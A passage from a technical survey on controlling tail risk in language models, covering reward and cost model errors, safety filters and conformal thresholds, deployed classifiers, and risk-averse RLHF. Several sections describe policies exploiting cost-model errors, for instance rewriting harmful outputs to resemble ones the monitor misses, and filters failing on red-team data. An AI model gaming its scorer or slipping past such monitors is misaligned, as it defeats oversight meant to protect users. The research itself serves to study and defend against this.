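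When the large rewards come from errors and the true value is light-tailed, a policy's reward can grow without limit while its true value is no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist, though training may not find them.

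Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's true value grow without limit. They concede that independence probably fails in practice. For instance, verbosity may raise the reward while lowering the true value.

Their tests of two open reward models mostly suggested light tails. One of the models, Starling 7B, gave 16,000 responses from a chat model scores that roughly followed a bell curve, although its scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high rewards. Using the best example they found 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These tests measured only the reward, and a light-tailed reward suggests but doesn't prove that its errors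 are light-tailed too.

Both tails matter for costs. During training, a policy exploits scores that are too low, so the danger is a heavy lower tail. Replacing negative costs with zero removes this danger because no response can then earn an unlimited bonus for apparent safety. CS-RLHF has a similar effect because it limits cost scores to between 0 and 1. But a harmful response that scores zero still receives no penalty.

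The upper tail matters for measuring risk. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error in a score is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of responses scoring above a threshold approaches the overall average as the threshold rises. This result is about probability, so it also applies to costs. Suppose true costs follow the bell curve from the start of this section, but one output in 1,000 gets an extra 20 points by mistake. The 0.1% of outputs with the highest scores then have an average score of about 20 but an average true cost of about 0, while the 0.1% with the highest true costs average 3.4. Training against the highest scores would therefore mostly suppress outputs that were scored too high by mistake.

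The entropic risk measure is especially vulnerable because, for a heavy-tailed cost, the average of $e^{tC}$ is infinite for every positive $t$. Conditional value at risk stays finite as long as the average cost does, but a few large errors can still dominate it. Kwa and colleagues did not test cost models, so it is uncertain how heavy-tailed those models' errors are.

### Judging a policy by its own cost model

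The cost model used to train a policy is a poor test of whether training worked, because any error the policy learned to exploit will also affect the evaluation. Suppose 100 of a policy's 10,000 outputs are harmful. The cost model gives 90 of them a score of 8, but gives the other 10 the same −2 as every harmless output. Conditional value at risk at the worst 1% is then 7. It falls to −2 if the policy learns to replace the 90 detected outputs with harmless ones, but also if it learns to rewrite them to look like the 10 the cost model missed. The true rate of harm falls to 0.1% in the first case and stays at 1% in the second.

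A second model is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and with a separate language model not trained on those data. The separate model revealed more reward hacking. However, its judgments are still not human judgments, and two language models may miss the same problems.

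Much of the evidence for safer training is weaker because it relies on learned cost models to judge the results. HC-RLHF's 30 trials used its own learned cost model to decide whether a policy had failed, and the same model rated at least 97% of its responses safe. In Peng and colleagues' tests of RePO, GPT-4o judged far fewer responses safe than the cost model did, although the two sets of prompts were largely different.

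The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of the responses that the cost model scores as safe, since exploited errors would be among them. Rare harms require large samples. If one such response in 1,000 is harmful, raters need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If one in 10,000 is harmful, they need to read about 30,000.

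## Blocking or choosing outputs by tail risk

Developers also use cost scores after training, to decide whether a user should see a response. The policy generates a response, a cost model scores it, and a program shows it to the user if the score is below a threshold. Otherwise, the program can show a refusal, sample another response from the policy, or send the case to a more accurate model or a human reviewer.

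Many chatbots show text while they are still writing it, so the filter has to run during generation. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested a simple monitor that checks a score for the text so far at each step and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a fixed threshold. Every check adds another chance of a false alarm. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless response that went through 100 checks would have a 9.5% chance of at least one. Schirmer and colleagues therefore calibrate the threshold on complete responses and conversations instead of single checks.

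### Which distribution a filter can use

A filter that judges one finished response can't use the distribution of costs across possible outputs, because the output is already fixed. It can still use a predicted distribution of ratings for that response or an ensemble's estimate of model uncertainty.

Suppose raters score harm from 0 to 1. Everyone gives response 1 a score of 0.30. For response 2, 80% of raters choose 0.10 and 20% choose 0.90.

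| Measure | Response 1 | Response 2 | Threshold | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.28 | Response 1 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Response 2 |
| VaR, worst 20% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Neither |
| VaR, worst 10% | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Response 2 |

With a threshold on the mean, the filter blocks response 1, which everyone finds mildly objectionable, and passes response 2, which a fifth of raters find very harmful. Conditional value at risk reverses both decisions. Value at risk at the worst 20% passes both responses, because exactly 80% of response 2's ratings are 0.10, so its 80th percentile is 0.10 and doesn't reflect the higher ratings.

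The filter would use predicted ratings, so small prediction errors could change its decisions. If the model predicted that 10% of raters, instead of 20%, would choose 0.90, response 2's conditional value at risk would fall from 0.90 to 0.50, which is the threshold. None of the models described earlier has been shown to predict the tail of harm ratings that precisely.

The same numbers could come from an ensemble in which four cost models score a response at 0.10 and a fifth scores it at 0.90. In that case, the high score may be a mistake that a human reviewer could correct.

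A filter on the prompt has more information, because it can sample several responses before showing any of them and use the spread of their costs. If eight of ten responses score 0.10 and two score 0.90, the policy is fairly likely to answer this prompt harmfully, and the developer might refuse the prompt altogether.

The filter's score for the response it is about to show may be wrong. Scoring other responses to the same prompt, which the user will never see, can help show how likely an error is. Suppose the cost model catches 95% of harmful responses and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. If 20% of the responses to a prompt are harmful, about 1 in 80 of those that pass the filter is harmful. If only 0.1% are harmful, the figure is about 1 in 20,000. Small samples usually miss rare harms, though. A harm that occurs in 1% of responses has a less than 10% chance of appearing in a sample of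 ten.

### Choosing among several candidates

A developer who has sampled several responses can show the best one instead of refusing. Ordinary best-of-$n$ sampling picks the candidate with the best mean score, which in the example is response 2. Choosing by lowest conditional value at risk would pick response 1.

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the entropic risk measure. It scores satisfaction instead of harm, so it reverses the sign and gives a candidate with rater rewards $R$ the value $V_t=-\mathrm{Ent}_t(-R)$. The basic rule picks the candidate with the highest $V_t$. One variant first excludes candidates whose $V_t is too far below the mean, which sets an explicit limit on disagreement. Another picks the candidate with the least disagreement among those whose $V_t$ is within a small margin of the highest.

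The choice of $t$ can change which response has the lower risk. In the example, the entropic measure at $t=0.5$ gives response 2 a risk of 0.288, which is still below response 1's 0.30. At $t=1$, response 2's risk is 0.319, so response 1 has the lower risk.

Zou and colleagues also give a statistical reason for penalising spread. With only $n$ ratings per candidate, the true mean of a controversial response is harder to estimate. They derive a cautious estimate of roughly $\hat\mu-\lambda\hat\sigma$, where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratings and $\lambda$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\log(K/\delta)/n}$ for $K$ candidates and an error probability of $\delta$. This penalty guards against sampling error and shrinks to zero as the number of ratings grows. The entropic penalty is for disagreement itself, so it remains even with unlimited ratings.

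People then rated the chosen responses to MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. The average score was 7.56 for ordinary best-of-$K$ and 8.08 for the variant that favours less disagreement among near-equal candidates. On the worst 10% of prompts, the average rose from 6.73 to 7.62. The gain came mostly from prompts on which raters had disagreed. The variant won 51 comparisons and lost 4 on the prompts with the most disagreement, while the two methods tied in 80 of 100 comparisons on those with the least.

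Surprisingly, a rule designed to avoid bad outcomes also raised the mean, which best-of-$K$ is supposed to maximise. One likely reason is that picking the highest of several noisy estimates favours candidates whose scores are too high by luck, and a penalty on spread removes some of them. The figures for the worst 10% describe the prompts with the lowest average ratings, so a prompt with a good average could still have a few very dissatisfied raters. The raters judged satisfaction, so the experiment also gives little evidence about rare harms.

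Deployed systems rarely have several human ratings for each candidate. As a substitute, Zou and colleagues reword each candidate several times while preserving its style, score every version with a reward model, and measure how much the scores vary. This spread had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after they controlled for length and average reward. The spread directly measures the reward model's sensitivity to wording, which is closer to model uncertainty than to a distribution of human ratings. If the model consistently overrates a harmful response however it is worded, the spread will be small and the penalty will have little effect.

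Selection can also balance the mean against the tail. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[C]+\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C),$$

where $\lambda$ now runs from 0, for the mean alone, to 1, for the tail alone. In the example with two responses, any $\lambda$ above 0.0625 is enough to favour response 1. The paper applies the formula to the costs of a diffusion model's outputs and adds a penalty for drifting from the original model. Rockafellar and Uryasev's trial threshold $\eta$ makes this practical. Once $\eta$ is fixed, each output has a cost of its own, with an extra charge for any amount above $\eta$, and existing methods for steering a diffusion model towards low-cost outputs still work. Methods that steer a language model one token at a time could use the same adjusted cost.

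### Setting a threshold from labelled data

The thresholds of 0.28 and 0.50 in the example are arbitrary. Conformal risk control, a family of statistical methods, instead uses labelled data to set a threshold that keeps a measure of harm below a limit.

*CORA* (2026) uses a basic version for AI agents that operate phone apps. Developers collect $n$ actions, label each one harmful ($\ell_i=1$) or harmless ($\ell_i=0$), and record its risk score $s_i$. They then choose the highest threshold $\theta$ for which

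$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i\le\theta]\Big)\le b.$$

The sum counts the harmful actions that would pass the filter, and the extra 1 allows for the next action being harmful. With 999 labelled actions and a limit $b$ of 1%, at most nine harmful ones may pass. The limit applies to the harmful actions that pass as a fraction of all proposed actions, including blocked ones. If the filter blocked half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of those it let through could be harmful.

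This guarantee holds on average over possible sets of labelled data, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that is too lenient. Schirmer and colleagues compare it with a stricter version that replaces the estimated risk with an upper confidence bound. The stricter version meets the limit with a stated probability, such as 95%, but it blocks more outputs or needs more labels. Both versions control an average loss, so a severe harm counts no more than a mild one unless the loss measures severity.

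Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, extend the idea to tail measures. They take $n$ prompts, sample several responses to each, and obtain a human harm rating and a machine score for every response. They then keep only the responses with machine scores below a trial cutoff $\theta$. The quantity $r_i(\theta)$ is the worst human rating among the responses kept for prompt $i$. If none remain, the model refuses and $r_i(\theta)$ is zero. Raising the cutoff can only add responses, so $r_i(\theta)$ never falls as $\theta$ increases.

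They then estimate the tail measure of these $n$ ratings and add a margin for sampling error. For conditional value at risk, the cutoff must satisfy

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha(\theta)+z_{1-\delta}\,\frac{\hat\sigma(\theta)}{\sqrt n}\le b,\qquad \hat\sigma(\theta)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{sd}\big(\max\{r_i(\theta),\hat q\}\big),$$

where $\hat q$ is the estimated value at risk, $\mathrm{sd}$ is the standard deviation across prompts, and $z_{1-\delta}$ is 1.64 for 95% confidence. Chen and colleagues choose the highest cutoff that meets this condition along with every lower cutoff.

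Suppose the estimated conditional value at risk at the worst 10% is 0.22, the limit is 0.25, and the standard deviation in the formula is 0.08, so $\hat\sigma$ is 0.8. With 6,000 prompts, the margin is 0.017 and the bound is 0.237, so the cutoff is acceptable. With 600 prompts, the margin is 0.054 and the same cutoff fails.

Once the cutoff is set, Chen and colleagues suggest sampling responses until one scores below it. This differs slightly from the calibration, which counted a prompt as a harmless refusal if all its sampled responses scored above the cutoff. With unlimited sampling, the policy would eventually produce a response that passes for such a prompt. To stay within the guarantee, a developer should draw no more samples than were used in calibration and refuse if none passes.

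The machine scores don't need to be accurate for the guarantee to hold, because the human ratings determine the cutoff. If the machine scores agree poorly with the human ratings, the cutoff has to be lower, and the policy needs more attempts to produce an acceptable response. The method assumes that the machine scorer was trained on other data and that the labelled prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as the prompts users will send.

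Chen and colleagues tested this with 10,000 prompts designed to study toxic text and 40 responses to each from Llama 2 7B. They used 60% of the prompts to set cutoffs and the rest to check them. Conditional value at risk stayed within limits between 0.15 and 0.35 for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of responses. But a toxicity classifier, Detoxify, rated the responses in place of people, and retrained versions of it supplied the machine scores. The two kinds of score had rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.78, and sampling took fewer attempts when the correlation was higher.

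The paper's main theorem holds only as the number of prompts grows without limit, although the paper claims finite-sample guarantees. The paper also tests two stricter alternatives that are valid for any sample size. One, based on the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, assigns the highest possible score to the most extreme quantiles. With 6,000 prompts and 95% confidence, it does so for the worst 1.75%, which makes it useless for certifying the worst 1%. The main method's margin would also be unreliable in the extreme tail, because only six of 6,000 prompts fall in the worst 0.1%.

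When every harm is equally severe, a tail limit adds nothing to a limit on how often harm occurs. If harmful outputs cost 1 and all others cost 0, conditional value at risk at the worst 1% is the share of harmful outputs divided by 0.01, as long as that share is below 1%. Developers who label outputs only as safe or unsafe can therefore limit how often harm occurs, which is simpler.

### Choosing a system prompt

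Calibration can also apply to a model's whole configuration, including its system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer adds to every user's query. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) runs each candidate system prompt on a set of test queries and discards any whose upper bound on the chosen risk measure exceeds the limit. It then picks the remaining prompt that performs best on another measure, such as helpfulness.

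In their chatbot experiment, Zollo and colleagues compared 20 system prompts on 3,500 queries. They wanted 95% confidence that at most 7.5% of responses would have a toxicity score above 0.05. If the true share for one prompt were exactly 7.5%, about 262 of its 3,500 responses would exceed that score on average. To be 95% confident that the true share is lower, a developer could accept no more than about 237. Testing 20 prompts makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by chance, and splitting the 5% risk equally among them lowers the limit to about 219. Zollo and colleagues used a stricter bound that covers every quantile at once.

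The system prompt with the best average helpfulness exceeded the toxicity limit on held-out queries, while the one their method chose met it. A developer would have struggled to guess which was safer, since one asked the chatbot to provide accurate information, share wisdom and be friendly, and the other asked it to spread positivity, share knowledge and be kind. However, the limit was on value at risk, so it did not restrict how toxic the worst 7.5% of outputs could be. The method can also use conditional value at risk.

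### When prompts change

All these guarantees assume that future prompts resemble the labelled ones. To test what happens when they don't, Zollo and colleagues calculated a bound on median toxicity from ordinary queries and applied it to red-team queries. The bound was 0.00078 and the actual median was 0.00083, so the bound failed, though only slightly.

They then corrected the bound using unlabelled red-team queries. A classifier learns to distinguish these from ordinary queries, which gives an estimate of how much more common each type of query is in the red-team data. Ordinary queries that resemble the red-team ones are more likely to be kept in the sample, and the method calculates a new bound from that sample, with an allowance for errors in the estimates. The corrected bound of 0.01541 held, but it was nearly 19 times the true value. Even this loose bound required about 39,000 red-team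 queries and the assumption that responses to any given query have the same distribution of harm in both settings. Developers can't collect such a sample for jailbreaks that haven't appeared yet. A median is also much easier to bound than a tail.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, found larger failures on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering factual questions. He set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another where the model's average error was above the target. Errors among accepted outputs exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each observed error didn't help at any of the seven step sizes he tried, although it helped when the data changed gradually. A stricter monitor certified none of the 16 cases, which avoided false assurance but required feedback on every output. For harmful text, people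 would have to label the blocked responses too.

### Wrongly blocked answers

Because harmful outputs are rare, even an accurate filter can block mostly harmless ones. Suppose 0.1% of a million outputs are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of them while wrongly blocking 1% of the harmless ones. It blocks 950 harmful outputs and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the blocked outputs are harmful. If it wrongly blocked 0.1% of the harmless outputs instead, about 49% of the blocked outputs would be harmful.

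Lowering the threshold catches more harmful outputs, but each additional one caught comes with a growing number of harmless outputs blocked. Suppose a lower threshold raises detection to 99% and false alarms to 3%. The filter would catch 40 more harmful outputs and wrongly block 19,980 more harmless ones, or about 500 for each additional harmful output caught. That could be worthwhile if the 40 outputs might help someone build a weapon, but absurd if they are only mildly rude. A tail measure can distinguish these cases as long as the scores measure severity.

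Kotte derives the smallest share of outputs that any filter must withhold. If losses range from 0 to 1, the average loss is $\mu$, and the average among the outputs shown must be at most $b$, the share is at least

$$\frac{\mu-b}{1-b}.$$

For a task with an average error of 24% and a limit of 10%, any method must withhold at least 15.6% of outputs. For rare harms, this minimum is much smaller. With the first filter above, 0.005% of the outputs shown are harmful. A perfect filter could reach the same rate by withholding about 950 outputs in a million, but this one withholds 10,940. Nearly all of the over-blocking therefore comes from scores that fail to separate harmful outputs from harmless ones, and changing the risk measure alone won't fix that.

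Score quality also varies with the setting. Schirmer and colleagues got almost perfect detection on one dataset with a classifier trained for it. But Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, detected less than 80% of harmful red-team conversations, even when the researchers allowed more false alarms.

Filters based on rating distributions may also block a harmless response because it discusses religion or politics in a way that a fifth of people dislike. Developers would need to count false alarms by topic and user group, since the total wouldn't show which are most affected.

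### Filters in deployment

Anthropic has described classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or 1 in 2,000 exchanges, while running in the background.

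Each classifier in these systems estimates a single probability that an exchange is harmful. For several versions, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. That threshold is the 99.9% value at risk of the classifier's scores on WildChat. It limits how often the filter interrupts ordinary users but doesn't directly limit the harm that gets through.

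They also reduce false alarms by using two stages. In one version, a classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a more accurate classifier, which makes the final decision. If 0.1% of all traffic were harmful and nearly all of it reached the second stage, about 1% of the exchanges there would be harmful. That is ten times the original rate, so a smaller share of the second classifier's alarms would be false. In the final system, the low-compute first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the language model's internal activations. Training averages the probe's scores over a window of consecutive tokens, which reduces the influence of extreme scores so that one token with a misleadingly high score can't flag an entire response.

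Google's filters for its Gemini models come closer to separating frequency from severity. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, they score each response for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Each category gets two scores between 0 and 1, one for the probability that the response is harmful and one for how severe the harm would be. The filter sorts each score into four levels, from negligible to high, and the developer chooses the level at which to block. When the filter blocks a response, it deletes the text and gives the model no feedback. Separate filters for child sexual abuse material and personal information are always on, but the configurable ones have been off by default since Gemini 2.5 Flash.

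Developers can block on probability alone or whenever either score is high enough. The second option can stop a response that is probably harmless but would be very harmful if the classifier were wrong. A threshold on the mean might miss such a response. Google's current guide says that the default method uses both scores, while an older reference page, *SafetySetting*, says that it uses probability alone.

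The Gemini API, a separate route to the same models, doesn't offer this choice. Google's *Safety settings* explains that it blocks on probability alone. "The robot punched me" might be more likely to count as unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although the second describes something more severe. Both kinds of rating are still in use, and Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists Gemini 4 Argon among the supported models.

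None of these documents from Anthropic and Google describes a deployed filter that uses a distribution of scores for a response, from either raters or an ensemble, or one that samples several responses to measure a prompt's tail risk. Other developers may have such filters, and companies don't publish everything they run. Google's severity score is the closest to a tail measure in the published designs, but it is a single number rather than a distribution.

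## Training a model against its worst outputs

A filter doesn't change the policy, which keeps producing harmful responses for the filter to catch. A developer can instead train the policy to produce fewer harmful responses by including a tail measure in the training objective. Existing methods differ mainly in whether they take the tail across a batch of responses to many prompts, repeated responses to one prompt, or the possible next tokens at each point in a response.

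### Risk-Averse RLHF

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) targets conditional value at risk with a small change to ordinary RLHF. In each iteration, the policy answers each of $B$ prompts once, and a fixed reward model scores the responses. PPO then updates the policy on only the $B_0$ responses with the lowest rewards, with the usual penalty for drifting from the reference policy. Unlike Safe RLHF, the method uses a single reward model and sets no limit on cost.

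The number of kept responses falls during training. If $i$ is the current iteration, $M$ the total number and $\alpha$ the target share, then

$$B_0=\begin{cases}B & \text{if } i\le i_0,\\ \big\lceil B\,\max\big(\alpha,\;1-K(i-i_0)\big)\big\rceil & \text{if } i_0<i<\lceil\rho M\rceil,\\ \lceil \alpha B\rceil & \text{if } i\ge\lceil\rho M\rceil,\end{cases}\qquad K=\frac{1-\alpha}{\lceil\rho M\rceil-i_0}.$$

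In the first experiment, training ran for 194 iterations with 128 responses in each batch, a target share of 40%, $i_0=30$ and $\rho=0.95$. The algorithm kept all 128 responses for the first 30 iterations, 94 at iteration 100, and 52 (the target share) only in the last ten iterations. Over the whole run, it kept about 73% of the responses, so the risk aversion was mild.

Training starts with the whole batch because a policy can't learn much about giving good answers from bad ones alone. The standard gradient for conditional value at risk gives each response in the worst share a weight of $R-\hat q$, where $R$ is its reward and $\hat q$ is the threshold of the worst share, and gives every other response a weight of zero. No weight is positive, so the policy learns what to avoid but isn't directly encouraged to repeat a good answer. Early in training, when the policy still handles hostile prompts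 badly, the worst 40% may contain hardly any good answers to them. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore start with a model already fine-tuned on positive text, train it on all its responses for a while, and then narrow the selection. They adapted this schedule from work on risk-averse reinforcement learning by Greenberg and colleagues.

The PPO update also departs from that standard gradient. It normalises the advantages, which measure how much better a choice turned out than expected, so that they average zero over the kept responses. Suppose three kept responses have rewards of −3, −2 and −1, and the threshold is −1. The standard weights are −2, −1 and 0. Ignoring PPO's learned predictions and centring the rewards gives weights of −1, 0 and 1. The update then makes the third response more likely, although every discarded response scored at least as well. Training can therefore still reinforce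 some of the kept responses, but it no longer follows the gradient of conditional value at risk.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on three text-completion tasks. In one, the policy had to complete IMDB film reviews with positive sentiment. In the other two, it had to complete Wikipedia comments (Jigsaw) and web text (RealToxicityPrompts) without toxicity. The table gives average rewards for GPT-2 (117 million parameters) on the hardest test prompts. Higher is better, and the figures after ± are standard deviations over three training runs.

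| Task | GPT-2 before training | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-Averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | −2.61 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Jigsaw | 0.35 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.66 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

The largest gain, on IMDB, is also the least certain. With three runs of each method and this much variation between runs, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The gains on the two toxicity tasks are smaller, but they far exceed the variation between runs.

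Chaudhary and colleagues call these tail scores, but they are averages over completions of prompts that already scored badly before the policy added anything (at or below −2.5 for IMDB and 5 for the toxicity tasks), not conditional value at risk. They show that the policy does better on such prompts, but they would not include a rare, terrible completion of a friendly prompt.

Training has a similar bias, because a tail taken across a batch mixes hard prompts with unlucky samples. Suppose a batch contains 20 hostile prompts, whose completions all score about −3, and 80 ordinary ones, whose completions score 2, except one that scores −1. Training on the worst 20% uses only the completions from hostile prompts and discards the ordinary one that scored −1. The method therefore mostly gives hard prompts more weight. That is useful if hostile users are the main worry, but it does little about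 rare failures on ordinary requests.

Risk-Averse RLHF also raised the average over all test prompts, from 4.29 to 4.58 on RealToxicityPrompts in a single run. This is odd because ordinary RLHF is the method designed to maximise the average. One likely explanation is that the risk-averse policy drifted further from the reference policy. The algorithm adjusts the weight of the drift penalty using only the kept responses, so the two methods may not have penalised drift equally. A fairer test would compare them at equal drift.

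The perplexity figures fit that explanation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a fixed text, here real positive reviews. On IMDB it rose from 44.32 with ordinary RLHF to 47.39 with the risk-averse version. It also rose as the target share shrank. With shares of 40%, 30% and 20%, perplexity was 46.34, 47.50 and 48.61, while the average reward was 1.57, 1.74 and 1.76. Reducing the share from 30% to 20% therefore increased perplexity but added almost no reward.

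Perplexity on text the policy didn't write is weak evidence of whether its own completions make sense. One prompt ended with "This movie was awful. The plot was stupid. The acting", and the risk-averse policy continued "was fantastic and I loved." The sentiment classifier scored this well because it measures positivity, and the same classifier had supplied the training signal. Chaudhary and colleagues checked whether the policy repeated a positive word over and over to raise its score, and did not find this. Vocabulary diversity also hardly changed.

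One larger experiment used the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on IMDB. The score on the hardest prompts was −1.11, compared with −1.51 for ordinary RLHF, and perplexity was 23.03, compared with 22.13. This was a single run, and a 24-hour server limit stopped it after 70% of the training data. To save memory, it used batches of eight responses and a fine-tuned GPT-2 as the reference policy. If the target share was 40%, as in the smaller IMDB runs, the final updates used only four responses each.

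GPT-2 and GPT-J are small and old, and neither was built as a chat assistant. Completing a given text is also a different task from deciding whether to answer a dangerous question. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test question answering.

### Taking the tail for each prompt

Liu and colleagues separate unlucky samples from hard prompts by drawing 32 responses to every prompt and taking the tail within each group. Their objective is

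$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,Y)\big)\Big],\qquad G(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,\alpha)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $r$ is a reward, so the worst share lies at the low end. The policy takes both the prompt and the share $\alpha$ as inputs, and is trained on several values of $\alpha$. The tail measure includes the drift penalty, so a response can fall in the worst share either because its reward is low or because the policy gives it a much higher probability than the reference policy does.

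Sorting the 32 responses would be the simplest way to find the worst share. Liu and colleagues instead train a small network to predict its threshold, $\eta(x,\alpha)$, from the prompt and the chosen share. The prediction serves as the trial threshold in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. For each sampled response, the derivative of the objective with respect to the threshold is

$$1-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}[G\le\eta].$$

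If the share is 20%, each response above the threshold raises it by 1 unit and each response below lowers it by 4. These changes balance when 80% of responses are above the threshold and 20% are below, which puts the threshold where the worst 20% begins.

The policy's own gradient multiplies $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x,\alpha)$ by the weight

$$\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}(\eta-G)_+-\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}[G\le\eta].$$

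Suppose the share is 20%, the threshold is 1, and $\beta$ is 0.05, the value used in the experiments. Responses with $G=5$ and $G=2$ both get a weight of 1. A response with $G=0$ gets −4.25, and one with $G=-3$ gets −19.25. Subtracting the same constant from every weight doesn't change the gradient on average, and subtracting 1 leaves the two good responses with a weight of 0. The policy therefore learns only from responses below the threshold, and most from the worst of them. Making those less likely makes the others more likely, because the probabilities add up to 1, but an adequate response and an excellent one get the same weight.

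This raises the problem that Chaudhary and colleagues solved with their schedule. Liu and colleagues instead draw the share at random from 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% throughout training. At 90% nearly every response counts, so mixing the shares may serve the same purpose.

The algorithm provably converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the objective, but this may not be the best policy. The bound on the sampling error in the threshold's gradient grows as $1/\alpha^2$, so it is 100 times larger when training on the worst 1% of responses than on the worst 10%. With 32 responses to a prompt, only about three count towards the worst 10%, and most groups contain no example of a harm that occurs in 1% of responses. The experiments only use shares of 10% or more.

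### Choosing the share at the time of use

A hospital and a creative-writing app might want different degrees of caution from the same model. With a fixed-share method, each would need its own training run. Liu and colleagues let the operator choose the share when using the model, by adding small sets of trainable weights called adapters. The original weights stay frozen. In each adapted layer, the effective weight matrix is

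$$W_\alpha=W_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{\lambda}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k(\alpha)\,B_kA_k,$$

where $r$ now stands for the rank of the adapters. Each product $B_kA_k$ is one adapter, built from two thin matrices so that it has few parameters. A small gating network turns the chosen share into mixing weights $m_k$ that add up to 1. There are five adapters of rank 8, with $\lambda=16$. A stricter setting might draw mostly on two of them and a looser setting on the other three, and training determines how the mixture changes in between.

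Liu and colleagues tried adapting either the final output layer or the attention layers, which determine how the model combines information from different parts of the text. Both worked better than writing the desired share into the prompt and training on that. The attention version did slightly better, and they used it in the remaining experiments.

They also explain why you can't simply train a strict model and a loose one and blend their outputs. Averaging the two models' logits, the raw scores behind their word probabilities, amounts to multiplying their probabilities together and rescaling. A response that is unlikely under both models therefore stays unlikely. If the strict model nearly always refuses, the loose one nearly always complies, and each gives a balanced answer a 1% chance, an equal blend raises that chance only to about 5%.

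The main experiments use Pythia-70M, a base language model with 70 million parameters, on IMDB, RealToxicityPrompts and the Safe RLHF data. An appendix repeats the Safe RLHF experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Liu and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each test prompt and averaged the lowest-scoring 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. They had not trained the policy at any of these percentages. In the Llama table below, the score is the negative of the cost, so higher scores are safer.

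| Method | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | −2.70 | −2.53 | −2.48 | −2.26 |
| No training, share stated in the prompt | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.59 | 1.76 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF at 90% | 5.68 | 6.73 | 7.67 | 8.86 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF at 10% | 8.59 | 8.79 | 9.17 | 9.25 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, a separate model for each column | 8.63 | 8.87 | 9.21 | 9.42 |
| Blend of the two nearest models | 7.26 | 8.24 | 8.54 | 8.73 |
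| Risk-conditioned policy | 8.68 | 8.85 | 9.20 | 9.44 |

The single risk-conditioned policy appears to do as well as four separately trained ones, but the model trained once at 10% comes within 0.2 points of the risk-conditioned policy in every column, including the worst 80%, where a looser model should have had the advantage. On these scores, a developer could train one strict model and have little use for an adjustable setting. The setting is worthwhile only if strictness has a drawback, such as more refusals, and these scores measure only safety. The IMDB results do show a trade-off. With Pythia-70M, the model trained at 10% scored 0.79 on the worst 80%, compared with 0.89 for the one trained at 90%, though the scores varied widely between runs.

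The comparison with Risk-Averse RLHF is also not quite fair. Liu and colleagues describe that method as optimising a tail for each prompt, but its algorithm ranks responses across the whole batch. They ran the official code and scored the results on a per-prompt tail, which the method was not designed to improve.

The policy's behaviour changes with the setting. Liu and colleagues varied the setting given to the Pythia-70M policy and scored its worst 20% of responses each time. The score was 8.55 at a setting of 16%, 7.12 at 34% and 6.12 at 46%. At a setting of 20%, the policy scored 8.54 with five adapters and 7.34 with one. A single adapter always gets a mixing weight of 1, so the one-adapter version ignores the setting. The gap therefore suggests how much the adjustable part contributes. Increasing the number of adapters from five to 16 changed the average score by only 0.39%, and 32 adapters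 did slightly worse than five.

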